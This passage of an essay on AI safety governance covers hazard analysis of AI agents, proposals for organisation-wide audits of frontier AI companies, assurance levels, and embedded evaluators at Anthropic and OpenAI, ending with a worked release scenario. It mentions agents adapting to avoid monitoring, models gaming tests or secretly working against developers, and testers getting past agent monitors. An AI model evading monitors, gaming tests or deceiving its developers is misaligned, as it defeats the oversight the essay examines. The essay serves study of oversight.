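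In practice, a company should prefer constraints that do not depend on the AI's cooperation. Carlucci and colleagues include several. The company should give an agent only the permissions its task requires, keep the evaluation criteria independent of the system under evaluation, and never depend on an agent so heavily that it cannot shut the agent down or reverse its work. An agent with few permissions can do less useful work, and none of these measures is certain to hold against a much more capable system.

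A hazard analysis of a learning system also goes out of date faster. An STPA of a valve stays roughly valid until somebody changes the plant, but a company may replace its AI model several times a year. Each replacement should count as one of Leveson's signposts and require staff to recheck the analysis's assumptions.

Both papers state the limits of their methods. Barrett and colleagues say that nobody can yet have evidence that their framework applies to AI far beyond human ability. No control structure would work if such a system were uncontrollable, but they reply that trying to draw one might persuade the designers not to build it. It might, but people under pressure to launch could also mistake a tidy diagram for proof of control. Carlucci and colleagues concede that FRAM's assumptions fail if an agent adapts strategically to avoid monitoring. Their four FRAM patterns don't require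 such an agent, so those findings are useful even to readers who doubt that one will ever exist.

### No evidence yet of harm prevented

Neither paper reports that its analysis prevented an accident or changed a real deployment. Barrett and colleagues used an imaginary agency as their example and did not compare their framework with any other. Carlucci and colleagues say that they have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice, and they decline to rank them without operating data. Barrett and colleagues also cite Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to a coding agent in 2025 and found that it could identify causes that less structured methods may miss. A company would still have to act on those causes for the analysis to prevent an accident.

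A developer could run a better test by repeating the fertiliser study on AI systems with known incidents, including some that its ordinary risk review had caught.

Google's training accident would be a good but demanding candidate for hazard analysis. Barrett and colleagues consider only the operation of an AI, and the control diagram in Carlucci and colleagues' STPA contains safety staff, a software engineer, an agent and a codebase. Neither model includes the team that decides what training rewards and penalises, so an analyst who copied either one would probably miss the cause of the accident.

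## Auditing frontier AI companies as whole organisations

Finding the cause of Google's training accident would have required asking the people who set up the run what the penalty acted on and whether anyone had checked, because testing a finished model could not have revealed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine the leading AI developers in this way, looking at the whole company and seeing information that it does not publish.

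The proposal covers developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones. It does not address models that anyone can download. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Private organisations would carry out the audits, because most governments struggle to hire enough experts and to keep up with the technology. Governments would set minimum standards for auditors and act against negligent ones.

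Several of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which already assess AI companies and would probably gain work from the proposal. They also know from experience what assessors have lacked. They report that in December 2025 most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and that few assessments examined how a company managed its risks.

### Why the company is the unit of audit

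Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from the interaction of three things: digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices. An auditor who examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole makes what they call an abstraction error. At an AI company, an auditor could do this in at least four ways:

| What the auditor examines | Mistaken conclusion | How it could prove wrong |
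|---|---|---|
| The model alone | The product is safe | The product lets the model delete files, which the test did not |
| Released products | The company has its AI under control | A more capable model, used only by staff, causes the harm |
| One version on one date | The current version is safe | Developers have changed the model since the test |
| The technology | The company will use it safely | Managers press safety staff to approve a release early |

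The second mistake has already mattered. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

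Auditors can also check the three areas against one another. Suppose a company tells its auditor that it has stopped training a risky model, and its software records show no such training. But the data centre's records show 10,000 chips running at full load for three weeks, and the company's list of projects accounts for only 6,000 of them. The auditor can then ask who authorised the use of the other 4,000, a governance question that an auditor who saw only the software records would have had no reason to ask.

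The paper cites Leveson's 2023 textbook and takes the same view that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, but it does not use STPA. It lists the areas an auditor should cover without giving a step-by-step method for working out how a decision in one area could cause harm in another. An STPA of the company could supply that method, and would also show the auditor which of the many records to read first.

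The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, poor information security, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered everything except incidents that did little harm or involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. This is a fair test of whether the categories fit harm that has already happened and been reported, but not of whether they fit the hazards of losing control over AI, which would mostly lie in the future.

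### Four levels of assurance

Some audits justify much more confidence than others, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More about the company as a whole, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
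| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

Only the highest level is meant to rule out serious deception. At lower levels, an auditor can find honest mistakes and some dishonesty, but a company that set out to mislead the auditor might succeed.

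What an audit finds depends heavily on who chooses the evidence. Suppose a company has carried out 200 training runs, and ten of them contain signs of a serious problem. If the company picks ten runs for the auditor to examine, it can easily avoid all the bad ones. Random selection by the auditor would give about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one bad run in a sample of ten, and about 90 per cent in a sample of 40. To sample this way, the auditor needs the right to choose and a complete list of runs, but no new technology. A dishonest company could still leave runs off the list, but the data centre's records would help the auditor detect this.

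Even a random sample of records fails if the records are false, as they were at the Tacoma foundry. To rule out false records, an auditor needs measurements that the company cannot easily alter. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for research and trials before anyone relies on the two highest levels.

Much of the public believes that a clean financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise much less, and they have never solved this problem. The levels should help with it, because a reader who sees "AAL-1" on a report can look up what the auditor took on trust. But the label could create a new misunderstanding if people read it as a grade for the company. A company with a reassuring AAL-1 report might be no safer than one that a thorough AAL-2 audit found dangerous.

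### Can an audit become a ritual?

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Joshua Kroll and colleagues include model-focused audits among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", which people perform because they are expected to, without asking how the rituals make anyone safer. Drawing on Leveson, they argue that good scores for fairness, safety or robustness are necessary but describe only one component of the system.

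One example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, and offered this as sufficient evidence that it was safe for the airliner. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. A test that focused on the subsystem's record could have given the same false reassurance.

Organisation-level audits answer part of this criticism, since an auditor who can interview staff and read internal records is more likely to learn why a company thinks its evidence is good enough. But these audits cover only the developer. Kroll and colleagues also describe an American healthcare model that used the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they were. Black patients spent less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. If a hospital chose the same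 measure while adapting a general-purpose model, an audit of the model's developer would probably miss it. Brundage and colleagues accept that separate checks would have to cover such uses.

An audit of a whole organisation can also become a formality. Shell reviewed its own business processes at Moerdijk every two years and rated them green. A better sign of a useful audit is that it finds problems the company would rather not have and somebody fixes them.

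There is some evidence of the first part. According to the publications list of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Later that year, another METR employee and someone from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. This kind of work is hard to perform as a formality, because the result depends on whether the testers get past the monitors. A follow-up test could establish whether the companies then repaired every weakness.

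A harder objection is that an audit needs stated criteria to compare the company with. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that anyone can clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a test because it learned in training to game the test.

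*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent board to write and revise audit standards, because fixed standards would soon fall behind the technology. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

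A board would help keep standards current and stop companies from choosing the easiest ones. It could not supply measurements that researchers have not yet invented, and a premature standard might give weak tests official approval. But Cotra's objection applies much more to claims about what a model is inclined to do than to the controls around the model. A board could start with those controls, because an auditor can already find out whether the monitors cover every internal agent, how long an alert waits before someone reads it, and who may grant an exception.

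### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him as saying that the evaluators would verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks.

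Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work on these terms. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

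OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own task:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
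| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its priorities within that run, and a second assessment, of the monitors, is planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, and a public report |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. Transluce's staff may use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and records of earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. OpenAI also approves each staff member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce controls what its report says, subject to OpenAI's requests to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish results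 about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

That last restriction affects the models that outsiders can't test in any other way. If the assessors found that an internal model was deceptive and a released one was not, the public would read only about the released one. The committee would know about both, but any response would depend on the committee.

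Another condition, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), bars Apollo Research from publishing what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But auditors often first learn how people really work from conversations, which were largely missing from the work on the Nimrod safety case. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

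Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe the limits of its work as essential. Transluce has a similar right, and will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. These rights matter because readers who know that an assessor asked for training records and did not get them can give its conclusions less weight.

OpenAI's scheme gives its assessors less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the scheme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and that the work is happening at all. Transluce expects to return in early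 2027 with broader access, though the details are not final.

OpenAI had also published principles for its assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle is that the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers usually allow this too, because publishing an unfixed weakness invites attacks. The delay is harder to justify for a finding about management, which gives attackers nothing to exploit.

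None of the published terms described here lets an assessor delay or stop a release. Transluce can take a disagreement over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's committee, and it can raise concerns with the committee directly. Amodei's promise covers verifying, reporting and helping to assess. The evaluators can therefore give feedback, but they lack the authority that the Navy's separation of powers gives its safety office.

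### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives the first results of its work inside Anthropic under these terms. It covers the models that the company had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic would have had some reason to suppress the second finding if it had been able to.

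The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that redactions had been made, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

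The redactions matter more here because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader who cannot see that evidence has to trust the assessor's judgement, whereas a reader who is told that a gauge reads 12 bar against a limit of 10 loses little by not seeing the gauge. This illustrates Cotra's warning, in the subtitle, that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement.

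Assessments of frontier AI companies can be published with less redaction than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report notes otherwise, none of the four companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since details of how a company speeds up its research are more valuable to competitors.

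One remedy is to let a second team see the full evidence and publish only whether it agrees with the first. The two teams would probably share training, colleagues and assumptions, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent judges. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to boards, and in some cases to regulators, which would at least show the evidence to someone with power over the company.

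Publication can still lead to changes. In May 2026, METR (2026) released its original review of an earlier Anthropic report and an updated review, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated. An auditor would then want to know whether anything besides the report had changed.

### Who pays, and who can end the contract

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from the audit. He also considers METR too small for the job, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

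The first complaint is fair, but it is hard to act on immediately. The few people who understand these systems well enough to assess them mostly know one another. Excluding everyone with a friend at an AI company might leave only auditors who could not tell a good answer from a bad one. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. An assessor could also, with little effort, keep staff from working on audits of companies where they have close personal ties.

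METR's early-warning finding is some evidence against the strongest form of the complaint, but it is an easy case because METR still agreed that the risk was low. A harder test of METR's independence will come when it thinks a company should stop something profitable.

Auditors can also depend on their clients financially. Accounting firms that audited Enron and Wirecard failed to prevent disastrous frauds, and Brundage and colleagues see such cases as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. This dependence is difficult to avoid in AI. Even a firm that audited all four companies in METR's 2026 report and charged them equally would get a quarter of its income from each, while an accounting firm with 200 similar clients could lose one with little effect on its income.

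Transluce avoids this by taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, enough to plan a lot of work. But donors can stop giving or have their own agendas, and it would be hard to fund deep audits of every developer every year through donations.

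Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which he takes as a sign of Goodfire's good motives. But Goodfire may still have a reason to stay on good terms with a potential buyer, and its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. Its work may well make the models safer, but it is more like consultancy than an audit that outsiders could rely on.

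The developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a separate body could choose each company's auditor. No company could then punish a critical auditor by withholding the fee, but a company could still withhold access unless the law required it to cooperate.

Audit arrangements currently depend mainly on promises and contracts. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI links its own scheme to the same accord. Mowshowitz notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to act. Brundage and colleagues compared their four kinds of risk with Californian and New York legislation and the European Union's code of practice, and found that each of these covers some or all of the risks. But a company required to manage a risk is not necessarily required to admit an outside auditor. Where audits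 are voluntary, the companies most willing to accept them may be those that need them least.

### Conclusions that expire

An audit of an AI company, like a hazard analysis of its models, goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. This is the same idea as Leveson's leading indicators, applied to the auditor's own report.

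METR's review of Anthropic's July models came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it describes. In the meantime METR published an evaluation of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. The review was still a useful check on the company's reasoning in the summer. A customer deciding whether to trust the model on sale in November would have needed something newer. METR's October assessment, published the same day as the review, partly met that need.

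Different parts of a company change at different speeds, so Brundage and colleagues propose combining three kinds of checks. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automatic monitoring would track day-to-day changes in the product's behaviour.

It is difficult to decide which changes should invalidate an audit's findings. If every small weekly update did so, a six-week audit would never produce a valid finding. But a company could change almost everything and keep its clean report if findings lapsed only when the model's name changed. An auditor could link each finding to what it depends on. A finding that staff read alerts within an hour should lapse if the company halves the monitoring team, but need not if it adds a new login page. The company usually learns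 of a change first, so it must also have a duty to tell the auditor.

### A model release, worked through

The following original analysis applies STPA to an imaginary company whose agreement with its embedded evaluator resembles Transluce's with OpenAI. The loss is serious harm to people outside the company. The hazard is that a publicly released model has dangerous abilities or tendencies that its safeguards cannot contain. The safety constraint is that nobody may release a model until tests have shown that the safeguards work for that exact version.

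| Who | Responsibility | Authority | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board's safety committee | Make sure that managers respect safety limits | Question managers and overrule them | Managers' reports and the evaluator's full report |
| Release decision-makers | Decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards | Approve, restrict, delay or withdraw it | Test results and advice from safety staff |
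| Safety staff | Test the model and its safeguards | Recommend changes or a delay | Tests, monitoring and incident reports |
| Embedded evaluator | Judge whether the company's tests would reveal dangerous behaviour | Request access, complain to the committee and publish a redacted report | The models, records and people that the company makes available |
| Regulator | Enforce the law | Demand information and impose penalties, where the law allows | The company's filings and the evaluator's public report |
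| Public | None, although they may suffer the harm | Stop using the product, complain or vote | The public report, news and their own experience |

A diagram of the links between these rows shows several gaps. The evaluator has no link to the release decision, and its report may appear after the model goes on sale. The committee receives the full report, but nobody has to respond to it. The regulator sees only the redacted version. Nobody has to tell the evaluator when developers change a model it has tested.

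The company also approves the evaluator's staff and decides what they may see, so the organisation being audited controls the feedback its evaluator receives. The evaluator can report a refusal, which limits the damage but does not supply the missing evidence.

The most serious unsafe control action is that the decision-makers approve a release after developers have changed the model since the evaluator tested it. It could happen like this:

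1. The evaluator spends six weeks on one version and reports no serious problem.
2. Customers in an early trial complain that the model refuses too many harmless requests, so developers train it a little more.
3. The extra training also makes the model more willing to help with cyberattacks.
4. Safety staff repeat the company's standard tests, which do not cover that kind of attack, and the model passes.
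5. The decision-makers see a good test result and a favourable outside report in the same file. They believe that independent experts have cleared the model, and they release it.

Everyone in this account has done their job. The evaluator's report accurately describes a version that no longer exists, so it has given the decision-makers a false process model. Without the report, they might have been more cautious. An outside assessment can therefore make a release more dangerous if nobody controls how people use the assessment.

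The company could fix part of this in a day by marking every finding with the model version and checking it against the version awaiting release. It could also be required to tell the evaluator about any further training, and the evaluator could then say which findings still hold and which tests it needs to repeat. Before each release, decision-makers should answer every serious finding in writing. Those answers should go to the committee with the full report, and to the regulator if the law provides for it.

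It is less obvious whether the evaluator should be able to block a release. The Navy's safety office can delay a submarine, but the Navy owns the submarine and answers to an elected government. A small nonprofit with a veto over a major company's products would answer to neither voters nor customers, and it might block safe releases or allow unsafe ones. The company would also have a strong reason to pick an evaluator who never used the veto.

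A temporary hold would be easier to defend. If the evaluator reported a serious problem that the decision-makers had not resolved, the release would wait until the board's committee had ruled on it, with a deadline of perhaps ten working days. The committee could overrule the evaluator, much as NASA's Administrator overruled his safety staff in 2006, but it would have to do so knowingly and in writing. The company should publish how often the committee does this. If it overruled 19 holds out of 20, a regulator would have good reason to investigate whether the evaluator was raising false alarms or the committee was approving releases too readily.
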